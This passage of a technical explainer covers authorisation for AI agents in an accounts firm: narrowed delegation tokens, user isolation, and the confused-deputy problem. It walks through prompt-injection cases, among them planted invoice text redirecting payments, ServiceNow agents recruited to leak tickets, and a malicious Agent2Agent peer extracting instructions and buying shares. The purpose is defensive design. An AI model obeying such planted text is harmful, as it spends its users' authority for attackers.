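Muruaga's design, published in August 2026, puts the decision in a gateway outside the model. It describes a scope as four sets: the resources R, the action types A, the data classifications D, and the prohibited combinations of actions X. When 117 starts a subagent, the gateway combines 117's scope with the scope of the subagent's role:

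```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

The subagent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and must follow every prohibition in either. If the "invoice checker" role allows reading invoices from all of the firm's suppliers, 118 can still read only those from Ana's 12, because 117 can access only those. Adding the task's own limit would reduce that to supplier 7. Roles written in advance suit subagents with narrow, recurring jobs better than they suit the main agent.

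Each subagent also inherits six budgets, including limits on cost, irreversible actions and further delegation. Muruaga proves that the resources a compromised party can reach never increase from one step of the chain to the next, though they may stay the same if a role removes nothing. In 99 scripted chains of two to eight steps, the gateway made the expected decision every time. Muruaga wrote both the scenarios and the software, so the results mainly show that the code follows the rules.

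Narrow grants can also block legitimate work. Instance 118 may find that supplier 7's invoice refers to a credit note filed under supplier 9, which its grant doesn't cover. Ibrahim and Li object more generally that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. They propose keeping delegations in a central graph of relations between users, agents and resources. A service would check the graph at each request, as well as conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds".

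A change to the graph would take effect without a new token, but every request would depend on the graph. For a subagent with a five-minute job, it is simpler for 118 to ask the platform for a second token.

### Transaction tokens and the Agent Identity Protocol

After a request leaves the agent, it may pass through more services, such as when the invoice system fetches a document from an archive. OAuth transaction tokens accompany a request through the services of one organisation, so the archive can still trace the request to Ana's task. An IETF draft called *Transaction Tokens for Agents* adds fields for the agent and the person it represents.

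*AIP* considers transaction tokens a good way to preserve the user's identity within a single organisation, but finds no rules in them for narrowing authority. On that reading, the tokens improve the record, but the archive would receive the same authority as the invoice system unless the firm limited it in some other way.

*AIP* proposes the Agent Identity Protocol (March 2026), which records each delegation and narrows the authority passed on. It uses a signed JWT for a single delegation step and a Biscuit token for longer chains. The Biscuit token's first block contains the original grant, and each delegation adds a block that names both parties, narrows the scope and states the purpose. In the paper's example, an orchestrating agent may use any tool and spend $5.00. It lets a research agent search and browse with a budget of $0.50, and the research agent lets a short-lived subagent only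 search, with a budget of $0.10. The subagent can add a final block that reports its result and cost.

The short-lived subagent doesn't need an entry in any directory because its public key serves as its name. This avoids the roughly ten-second delay that a new SPIRE registration could cause. But under the protocol, the parent agent generates the subagent's key pair. Unless the parent deletes its copy of the private key, it can sign as the subagent, and nobody can tell from the record which of them acted.

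Prakash, the protocol's author, measured its speed and tested it against attacks. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, so a chain of five fits in under 2.5 kilobytes, and checking it takes less than a millisecond. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. These tests, all run on one laptop, show that the cryptography adds little data or delay, but not how the protocol performs across real networks.

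In the security test, the protocol rejected all 600 attacks, 100 of each of six types. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six types. They did not stop an agent from delegating more times than the grant allowed or leaving the purpose of a delegation blank. The protocol introduces the rules against both, so plain JWTs had no way to pass those two tests. An agent can also satisfy the second rule dishonestly, since any text will do as a purpose.

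The spending limits apply to each token separately and don't add up what several subagents spend.

### The test in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi tested narrowing between agents most directly. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, and ask what the rest of the system can still prevent. Their paper, dated 31 August 2026, considers four threats:

- Planted text induces an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker (the confused deputy).
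- The attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere.
- Planted text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- The attacker takes over a subagent that has more authority than its task needs.

They derive eight requirements from these threats. Authority should be traceable to a person and tied to one workload. It should narrow each time it is passed on, and it should expire soon. Keys should change automatically, revocation should take effect promptly, and the log should reveal tampering. Something outside the model should make every access decision.

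Dantuluri and Sundi first built a baseline system that gives every subagent the same broad bearer token and lets the model decide what is allowed. All four attacks succeeded, which was inevitable because the system had no controls. Their survey of four widely used products is more informative.

| Product | How they examined it | Threats prevented by default | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
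| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| MCP authorisation rules, July 2026 | Read the specification | Token theft, in part | Short lifetimes in full, five others in part |

The first three are toolkits for building agents, and Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none is presented as controlling access. A developer who relies on the defaults still gets no protection. Dantuluri and Sundi report that Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion in an independent audit of LangGraph and two other toolkits. Their ratings of MCP are less solid because two tables in the paper give conflicting results for key rotation, revocation and logging, though both list MCP as not narrowing authority between agents.

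Their remedy is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Before 117 delegates a subtask to 118, it requests a new token from the broker. The broker limits the token to that subtask, ties it to 118's workload identity and gives it a short lifetime. The broker signs tokens with HMAC, as macaroons do, but it also narrows each token itself, so the design is closer to token exchange. Every tool call also passes through the broker, which checks the token without using a model and logs the chain.

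The broker blocked all four threats. The result for the confused deputy is narrower than it sounds, because a scope check can't stop misuse that stays within the subagent's task. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design:

- forging a token from scratch, or with a guessed secret
- removing a restriction, widening one, or making one unreadable
- tying a stolen token to a different workload, or replaying it unchanged
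- requesting a wider scope during an exchange, or delegating a token that belongs to another workload
- using an expired token, or one derived from a revoked token

It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In the last test, Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 delegation scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent could perform all 8,100 with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each access decision took about 2.6 microseconds, and each exchange took about 5.4.

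These figures show that the program works as designed. The 200,000 forgeries might have exposed a crude bug, such as accepting a token without a signature, but random guesses have practically no chance against HMAC. The figure of 1.5 is the average size of the tasks in the scenarios. If the tasks had needed 300 actions, a compromised subagent would have reached 300. Dantuluri and Sundi say that the size of the reduction matters less than the fact that a subagent's reach no longer grows with the environment.

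The reduction would be much smaller at the accounts firm, because Ana's own limits have already removed most of what a shared, firm-wide token would allow. Instance 117's macaroon covers 24 combinations of supplier and operation, and 118's covers one.

The test doesn't show whether anyone can define subtasks so tightly without breaking them. It didn't involve a live model, so no subagent stopped work because it lacked a permission. Dantuluri and Sundi also haven't connected the broker to any of the products they surveyed.

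Both work at VotalAI, which sells an agent security product called LLM Shield, and the paper presents that product as a production version of the same principles. They tested the small program, not the product, and haven't released the program's code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements, although they could build something similar from the description. The survey is easier to trust because it gives version numbers, so anyone can inspect those versions.

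### No common vocabulary for limits

Narrowing 118's authority to "read supplier 7's invoices" works only if every service that receives the token interprets those words the same way. Birgisson and colleagues leave the meaning of most restrictions to each service, as OAuth does with scopes, though they recommend a common library for basics such as expiry times and network addresses. *AIP* points out that two organisations could both use Biscuit and still be unable to interpret each other's tokens.

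Suppose the firm's document archive identifies suppliers by tax number and receives a token restricted to "S-07". It can't determine which documents the token covers. The safe response is to refuse the request, as Muruaga's gateway does with anything ambiguous. If the archive ignored the restriction, 118 could open every supplier's documents, even though every signature was valid.

Even when everyone agrees on what a label means, a rule that relies on it can fail if a tool is mislabelled. Muruaga's gateway sorts tools into types such as "read", "write" and "send externally". In a test on Agent Security Bench, a public set of attacks, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through. They used two data-exporting tools that the benchmark's classifier had labelled "write". An existing rule would have blocked them if the tools had been labelled correctly.

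Within the accounts firm, a short list of operations and a single set of supplier numbers would solve most of this. When two firms are involved, someone has to match one firm's terms to the other's, and a mistake can give a subagent more authority without anyone noticing.

### Permitted actions that are harmful together

Suppose 118 may only read supplier 7's invoices and another subagent, 119, may only send email. If 118 reports the supplier's bank details to 117, and 117 includes them in its instructions to 119, then 119 can email them outside the firm without any instance exceeding the permissions in its token. Narrowing the tokens further wouldn't solve this, because reading an invoice and sending an email are both reasonable on their own.

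Muruaga's gateway therefore records the types of action taken in a session, across the whole chain. It blocks any action that would complete a prohibited combination, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside the firm. This stopped all 544 attempts to steal data in InjecAgent, a public benchmark.

Muruaga also tested the gateway on AgentDojo, which has agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. To simulate a model under an attacker's control, the test inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Without the gateway, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data or money out succeeded, depending on the type of attack, and none succeeded with it. The gateway also compares each action with the declared task, which cut the success rate of attempts to destroy data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attempts to manipulate records or bookings from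 90.5% to 12.1%.

These benchmarks test a single agent with its tools, so they support the rules on combinations but don't show that a shared history works among subagents. Only the 99 scripted chains test that. Muruaga has published the code and data, which makes the results easier to check than Dantuluri and Sundi's.

The protection depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. Rules about pairs also miss indirect routes, such as copying data into a shared document and then sending the document to a colleague. Catching that requires a rule about three steps. The gateway doesn't connect actions in separate sessions. Within a session, it has to check requests one at a time, because otherwise 118 and 119 could act at the same moment and both pass.

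Legitimate tasks use some of the same combinations. Across all four AgentDojo areas, the share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and by 13.9 points without approvals. In banking, the area closest to the accounts firm's work, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approvals and to 50.0% without them.

Ana might well ask the agent to email supplier 7 about a mistake in an invoice, which requires reading and then sending. The firm could allow that combination for the task, but planted text in the invoice could then exploit the exception. A safer exception would allow email only to the address the firm has on file for supplier 7. Enforcing this requires checking each message's recipient, and Muruaga leaves checks on the details of individual requests to other software.

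## Keeping users apart when one agent serves many

Narrow tokens keep subagent 118 within Ana's authority, but they don't control where her suppliers' data goes after an instance reads it. The accounts agent also works for 39 other people, who share some of its parts with her.

### What the 40 employees share

| Shared part | Can it carry one user's data to another? | Can it carry authority? | What keeps users apart |
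|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only after training on users' data | No | Leaving users' data out of training |
| Configuration | Only if somebody writes data into it | Only if it contains a key | Keeping data and keys out of it |
| Memory | Yes | Only if it stores credentials | Checking permissions at each retrieval |
| Caches | Yes | Only if they store tokens | Separate entries for each user |
| Tool connections | Yes | Yes, if one stays signed in as somebody else | A separate connection for each user |
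| Stored tokens | Not by themselves | Yes | Choosing the token outside the model, and guarding the store |

The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so Ana's invoices can't reach a colleague through them unless the firm trains the model on old conversations. If the firm did that, it couldn't apply Ana's permissions to the invoice data in the weights, because weights don't store data as separate entries that an access rule could cover.

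Memory is a more likely route. Many agents save notes between tasks, and a note from Ana's task might record that supplier 3 gives a 4% discount for early payment. If all instances share one memory, a colleague's instance could retrieve that note a week later. The invoice system couldn't block this, because the colleague's instance would never contact it. Its log would show only Ana's original, permitted read.

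The firm could give each employee a separate memory, but then colleagues who work on the same supplier could not share notes. It could instead label each note with the supplier it came from and check the reader's permissions every time the agent retrieves one. If Ana then lost access to a supplier's invoices, she would also lose access to the notes from that supplier.

A cache stores results so the agent doesn't have to compute or fetch them again. If it files answers only by the question's wording, anyone who asks "What do we owe supplier 3?" gets the answer prepared for Ana. Filing them by the user's name as well prevents this. Model-serving software may also save its calculations for text that many prompts begin with. Reusing them can't put Ana's text into somebody else's reply, but an unusually fast response can reveal that another user recently sent the same text.

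### A shared tool server: Asana

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 to let customers' AI tools work with their projects and tasks. On 4 June, it found a bug that could have exposed one organisation's data to MCP users in another, and took the server offline. The data could have included project details, team discussions and uploaded files, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quoted Asana's notice to customers, reports no sign that attackers exploited the bug or that anyone viewed the data.

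The bug seems to have been there from the start and gone unnoticed for 34 days. Customers then waited another 12 days to hear about it. In status updates copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana described the server as "undergoing maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers.

SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, blames incomplete enforcement of access control. Users could reach data in other customers' accounts, as long as it was of a type they were allowed to see. The accounts firm would have the same fault if its invoice system checked that Ana may read invoices but not which suppliers' invoices she may read.

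Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that belonged to another organisation. This is hard to do if an agent has included the data in a summary that someone has since emailed to a client. SANS advises checking AI-generated summaries and answers too.

Asana disconnected its customers' tools and had the customers reconnect them by hand. It also keeps tokens for its MCP server separate from those for its ordinary API, which limits the damage from a stolen token. Separate tokens wouldn't have prevented the 2025 bug, because it didn't involve theft.

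A flaw in MCP's official TypeScript development kit can mix up users who share a connection, even when every permission check works. It isn't known to have caused Asana's bug. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a security advisory published on 4 February, explains that two clients may give their requests the same identifier. If both requests go through one shared connection object, a response can go to the wrong client. A second fault arises when several connections share one server object.

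OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10. If the accounts firm ran its invoice server on one of these versions, and Ana's instance and a colleague's both sent a request numbered 7, Ana might receive her colleague's invoice while the log showed two permitted reads. Creating a new server object and connection object for each client avoids both faults.

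### Three ways to divide one agent

The accounts firm gives each employee a separate main instance. Ana's instance has its own context and a token in her name, so if the model makes a mistake, it can reveal only what Ana is allowed to read. The instances can all run on weights already in memory, so the firm doesn't have to load another copy of the model for each employee. If the separation fails, the cause is probably a shared part such as a cache, and Ana may notice when a reply mentions a supplier she has never dealt with. The main drawback is that a private instance doesn't fit a group conversation.

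The firm could put one instance in the accounts team's chat channel and have it switch tokens with each request. When Ana writes a message, the agent's program attaches her token, and the invoice system applies her limits. The program has to take the sender's name from the chat platform, because if the model chose the token, a colleague might get Ana's by writing "this is Ana". A wrong token would be hard to spot, since the invoice system would log a valid request under the wrong person's name.

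Switching tokens doesn't clear the instance's context, though. Once the instance has read an invoice for Ana, it can repeat the contents to anyone in the channel without contacting the invoice system again. The program could start a fresh context whenever the sender changed, but that would amount to one instance per user.

The third arrangement is a shared agent with its own permissions, which gives everyone the same access. It suits information that all 40 employees may see, such as the firm's standard payment terms. There are no personal tokens to steal, and the agent keeps working when an employee leaves. If it has the employees' combined permissions, it discloses too much without any sign of trouble, as a shared service account does. If it has only the permissions they all share, it refuses many reasonable requests, which is the better failure because somebody will complain about it.

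One instance per user is the best choice for most of the firm's work. A shared agent is a useful addition for common information. Switching tokens is harder to justify because it keeps many people's data in one context and gives one program access to everyone's tokens.

### One store of tokens: Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had used OAuth to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so Drift held access tokens for all of the connected Salesforce accounts.

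According to a Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account, which held its code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took customers' tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. The thief also used tokens for Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

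Salesforce kept its customers apart as intended, but that didn't help once one thief had tokens for hundreds of them. The thief didn't need to trick the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims and published a detailed account (Cloudflare, 2025). The thief logged in on 12 August with the credential that Drift used, then returned over several days to count records and look up the system's limits. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job. Cloudflare learned of the problem six days later from Salesforce and Salesloft. Its staff found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though they found no suspicious activity involving those tokens.

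Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues widened their warning to every token stored in Drift or connected to it.

Vercel, a cloud hosting company, disclosed a similar attack on 19 April 2026. Trend Micro traces it to malware that infected the AI company Context.ai in about February. Attackers used Context.ai's compromised Google Workspace tokens to get into Vercel's internal systems. This exposed environment variables, settings where developers often keep keys, for a reportedly limited number of Vercel's customers. As with Drift, the damage spread from a supplier to its customer, and then to that customer's customers.

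The accounts agent's store of refresh tokens would be a similar but smaller target, since a thief who took the tokens could act for 40 people. Key-bound tokens would help only if the thief couldn't also use the private keys, so the firm shouldn't keep both in the same store. It could also delete tokens that no current task needs. Cloudflare recommends restricting integrations to known network addresses and watching for large exports or logins from unfamiliar places. These measures might have exposed the Drift thief, whose requests came under the integration's own name.

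### Ana and Ben in one conversation

Ana's colleague Ben may read the invoices of 20 suppliers, including 8 of Ana's 12. They open a shared conversation with the agent to prepare for a budget meeting. The agent could use every supplier that either of them may see (the union of their permissions) or only those that both may see (the intersection):

```
Union:        12 + 20 - 8 = 24 suppliers
Intersection:               8 suppliers
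```

| Rule | Suppliers available | Effect on Ana | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 24 | Can see 12 suppliers she has no permission for | Can see 4 suppliers he has no permission for |
| Intersection | 8 | Can't use 4 of her 12 | Can't use 12 of his 20 |

The union leaks each user's data to the other. Ben could learn what the firm pays Ana's other four suppliers just by asking. The intersection prevents this but stops the agent from looking up 16 of the 24 suppliers, even though one of the two users could look up each of those alone.

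Both problems get worse in larger groups, because each new member can only enlarge the union or shrink the intersection. If a trainee with no access to invoices joined the conversation, the intersection would contain no invoices, and the agent couldn't discuss any with anybody.

A third possibility is to use the permissions of whoever set up the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, so it may reveal them to everyone in the channel. According to the white paper, OAuth was designed for software that acts for one person, and there is no standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that everyone in a group shares.

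Its list of best practices recommends that an agent's permissions be consistent with those of the people who will receive its output. For a shared conversation, this means that the readers of a reply matter as well as the person who asked:

```
Usable suppliers = the asker's suppliers ∩ the suppliers every reader may see
```

If only Ana will see the answer to her question, the agent can use all 12 of her suppliers. If Ben will see it too, the agent can use 8. If the trainee is in the channel, the agent can use none there, but it can still send Ana a private reply based on her 12. This makes the agent much more useful than it would be if it applied the intersection of the members' permissions to everything it did for the group.

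The private reply should come from a separate instance. Otherwise, the shared instance's context would contain the invoice, and the model might mention it in its next answer to Ben.

People who join the channel later may also be able to read the agent's earlier replies. For sensitive details, the agent could post a link to the invoice instead of its contents, so that the invoice system checks the permissions of each person who tries to open it.

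This rule is stricter than the way people share information with each other. Ana might tell Ben about one of her four other suppliers because the budget depends on it, and she would be answerable for that decision. The agent could ask her before posting the same information. Occasional requests seem reasonable, though frequent ones would add to the prompts she already has to read.

Payments need a different rule, because the main concern is who has authority to make them. If Ben writes "pay it", the agent should use his token and payment limit, even if Ana started the conversation. The confirmation is still a reply, so it also matters who can read it.

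Inside the firm, existing tools could support most of this. A standard access token has one subject, so it can't name Ana and Ben as equal sources of authority. But the authorization server could issue a token in Ana's name with structured details that list only the 8 shared suppliers. The server would need the channel's membership list from the chat platform, and would have to issue a new token whenever somebody joined. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also suggests attribute-based access control, in which rules depend on facts about the user, the data and the situation, but warns that any implementation becomes complex. The firm can therefore use OAuth for shared conversations, but has to build the necessary changes itself.

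### When permitted pieces add up to something else

A reply can disclose too much even if it contains no invoice. Under the union of Ana's and Ben's permissions, Ana could ask for the firm's total spending on all 24 suppliers. She can work out the total for her 12 and Ben can do so for his 20, but neither has permission to see all the records behind the combined figure. If the firm has only those 24 suppliers, the agent's reply reveals to them the firm's total spending on suppliers.

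Security engineers call this aggregation. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to determine the sensitivity of data an agent has aggregated after gaining access to new tools, and whether users are authorised to see the combined response. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on aggregation as one of the two main unresolved gaps, along with enforcement while an agent is running.

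Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where information came from and where it can go. Aggregation is a problem of information flow, which the second record covers, so a correct delegation chain doesn't prevent it.

The firm could label every piece of data with its source and apply all the sources' restrictions to any reply based on them. Only someone with access to all 24 suppliers' data could then see their total. However, it is hard to tell which parts of its context a model used for a given sentence, so to be safe, the software would have to apply the restrictions on everything the instance had read. A long-running instance would gradually become unable to answer anyone, so this method works best if each task starts with a new context.

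Labels don't help when a user has permission to see every piece of information the agent combines. Suppose Ana may see that a department spent €410,000 on 13 suppliers, and may read the invoices from 12 of them. Her agent adds up those invoices, gets €385,000, and subtracts that from the total. The result shows that the department spent €25,000 with the thirteenth supplier, whose invoices she may not read.

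Ana could have done that subtraction in a spreadsheet, so the permissions are at fault, not the agent. But she would probably have had to look for the figure, whereas an agent might include it in a routine summary because it seemed relevant. To keep the amount secret, the firm would have to stop showing Ana the department's total, or combine the thirteenth supplier with others that she can't see.

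## Preventing an authorised agent from being misdirected: the confused deputy

Ana's instance has its own context, a token in her name and permission to do only what her task requires, but it still has to read documents that outsiders wrote. If text planted in an invoice leads the agent to pay a fraudster, its credentials are still valid. The agent is then a confused deputy, a party with legitimate authority acting for somebody who lacks it.

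### A compiler and a billing file

The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler could also write debugging information to a file whose name the user supplied.

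Tymshare's engineers later made the compiler record which language features people used. They stored these statistics in a system directory, so they gave the compiler permission to write to any file there, including the billing file. A user then entered the name of that file as the place to write debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the billing records.

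The operating system had already identified the compiler correctly, so better identification wouldn't have helped. The operating system needed to check whether the user was allowed to write to the billing file. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the system, with no way to specify which one it was using.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added. The engineers added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using. That worked for the compiler, but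 other programs needed more than two, and some permissions didn't involve files.

### Sending the authority with the request

Hardy's answer was the capability, a single object that identifies a resource and also authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing the file's name. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would not have a capability for it, so couldn't pass one to the compiler. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics.

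Unix has something similar in the file descriptor, a handle to one open file, which UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* use as their example. If the user's own program opens the file, the operating system checks the user's permission at that point, and the compiler receives only the handle.

This works well between programs. When instance 117 asks a subagent to read an invoice, it should send a token for that invoice with the request, rather than leave the subagent to find some permission that covers the job. The narrowed tokens for subagents allow this.

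Capabilities are less effective inside the agent. Separate parts of Hardy's compiler wrote the statistics and the debugging information, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. In an agent, a single model reads Ana's request, the firm's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one long text, then proposes a tool call. The invoice has no capability for payments, but instance 117 does. The program can't tell from the proposed call whether Ana or the invoice prompted it.

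Another problem with capabilities that pass through the model as text is that the model may repeat them to somebody else. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers a related case, the identifiers that a server issues so that an agent can resume unfinished work. Servers must not treat possession of such an identifier as authentication, and should tie it to the user in the verified token.

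### Planted text that borrows the reader's authority

Prompt injection is text, placed in material a model reads, that the model treats as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorisation, though people often describe it as a language problem to be solved by a model that is harder to fool. The agent has permission to read the invoice but not to follow instructions in it. If it follows them, the attacker is in effect making the request with Ana's authority.

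The damage therefore depends more on the authority the agent can use than on how clever the text is. A planted sentence is a nuisance if it reaches a subagent that can only read supplier 7's invoices, but the same sentence can lead to theft if the agent can make payments. Even a low success rate may be too high. If each planted invoice had an independent 0.2% chance of working, an attacker who sent 500 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Surapani and colleagues accept a small failure rate for text quality but not for irreversible actions.

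The agent can't ignore what it reads, since it needs the invoice to know how much to pay. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source that may authorise one. An invoice can supply an amount, and a trusted directory can supply evidence of who the proper recipient is, but neither can approve the payment.

Memory makes the distinction harder to keep. If the agent copies a false account number from an invoice into its notes, an instance that reads the note next month may take the number for something the firm already knew. Surapani and colleagues recommend that stored text from an untrusted source keep a label saying so.

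### A proxy that reuses consent

Software without a model can also be a confused deputy. Suppose the accounts agent reaches an outside payment company through an MCP proxy server, which passes on requests for many clients. The payment company treats the proxy as a single client with one fixed identifier. When Ana connects the accounts agent, she approves the proxy on the payment company's consent screen, and the company stores a cookie in her browser recording her approval.

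An attacker can then register another client with the proxy and get Ana to follow a link that starts a new request. The payment company sees the same proxy and cookie, so it skips the consent screen. The attacker's client gets access in Ana's name, although she approved only the accounts agent.

The protocol's guidance requires the proxy to keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and to check it before forwarding anything. Its consent page must name the client, the access it wants and the address that will receive the result. The automatic registration that this attack uses is being phased out, but the current *Security Best Practices* warn that some proxies remain exposed. OAuth's idea of consent still applies with a small change, which is that the proxy must ask the user to approve each client instead of asking once for itself.

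### A weaker agent that asks a stronger one

ServiceNow sells software for handling support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents to it. By default, agents deployed to the same channel form a team and can recruit one another. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security company, found that this lets a user with few permissions access other people's records.

Costello set up a user who could file tickets but not read anybody else's. The user filed a ticket containing a prompt injection. When an administrator triggered an agent that categorises tickets, that agent recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket's contents into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role or emailed data out. ServiceNow's protection against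 prompt injection was on throughout.

Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. A token that named both the administrator and the agent would not have helped, because the administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket. A narrower grant would have worked, because categorising a ticket requires only permission to read that ticket and set its category. A second agent with just those permissions couldn't have opened any other ticket.

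ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (November 2025), Costello calls the finding alarming because it is the expected result of default settings and "isn't a bug in the AI". Costello recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, but customers can make both changes without it.

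The request can also come from another organisation's agent. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied this in October 2025 using Agent2Agent, an open protocol for communication between agents. The researchers connected a financial assistant to a malicious research assistant. In one test, the user wanted a briefing on market news. Before answering, the research assistant asked harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's conversation history. In the other test, the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for.

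An ordinary user would have seen only the news summary at the end. Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol itself and hasn't seen the attack outside its own tests. Two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. The researchers recommend signed descriptions of each agent, but acknowledge that while these prevent impersonation, they can't stop a trusted agent from being subverted.

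If supplier 7's agent asked Ana's agent for a list of her open payments, a valid signature would show who was asking, but the firm would still need a rule about what suppliers may know. Surapani and colleagues want the receiving agent to apply its own policy twice, before it accepts a task and before it uses a tool. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, covers SEAgent, a system that tracks interactions between agents and tools in a graph so that its access rules can consider who started a chain of requests.

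### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose supplier 7 sends an invoice for €480 with an extra line containing a notice that the supplier has changed banks and a request to update the account number on file and pay into the new account. A fraudster with access to the supplier's email could have added the line. The agent might edit the supplier's record, or leave the record alone and put the new number in the payment.

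**Token scope.** Ana can read invoices and schedule payments but can't edit supplier records, so a token limited to her permissions stops the edit unless the agent has a second source of authority. If the firm had also let the accounts agent correct supplier records overnight under its own name, the agent's program might send the edit with that permission, and the supplier database would accept it, repeating the compiler's mistake. The firm can avoid this by giving the overnight job to a separate deployment, and by requiring both Ana's permission and the agent's for everything done at her request. (Requiring both at Tymshare would have saved the bills, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing to its statistics file for users who had no access to that file.) Limiting the token's scope doesn't prevent the redirected payment, because the agent needs permission to pay.

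**Restriction by supplier.** A token limited to supplier 7 protects Ana's other 11 suppliers, but the planted line concerns supplier 7, so both requests satisfy the restriction.

**A check on the exact arguments** compares each payment with the structured grant, which for an invoice might specify the supplier, the invoice number and the amount. A payment of €480 to the fraudster's account matches all three. The firm could add the account number to the grant, but it would be simpler for the payment system to take the number from the supplier's record and accept none from the agent. The record then needs strong protection, because once an attacker has changed it, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account even though the arguments are correct.

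A list of approved values is much safer here than a list of forbidden ones. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a program that uses a language model to look for ways around lists of forbidden commands. It tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

**Tracking where the data came from.** Software around the model can mark everything from the invoice as untrusted and apply the same mark to any value derived from it. The new account number then reaches the payment system marked as coming from the invoice, so a rule can block it regardless of why the model chose it.

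**Human approval.** Ana can stop either request if she sees the old and new account numbers side by side and calls the supplier on a number the firm already had, since one on the invoice could be the fraudster's. The approval prompt also has to come from outside the conversation, as it does on her phone. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk with three coding agents that asked for confirmation before merging a harmful change into a project, but displayed reasoning that made the change look safe.

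| Check | Editing the supplier's record | Paying €480 into the new account |
|---|---|---|
| Token scope | Stops it, unless the agent has its own permission to edit | Doesn't stop it |
| Restriction to supplier 7 | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Exact arguments | Stops it if only verified account numbers are allowed | Stops it if the account must match the record |
| Data tracking | Stops it | Stops it |
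| Human approval | Stops it if Ana verifies the change elsewhere | Stops it if she sees the account number and checks it |

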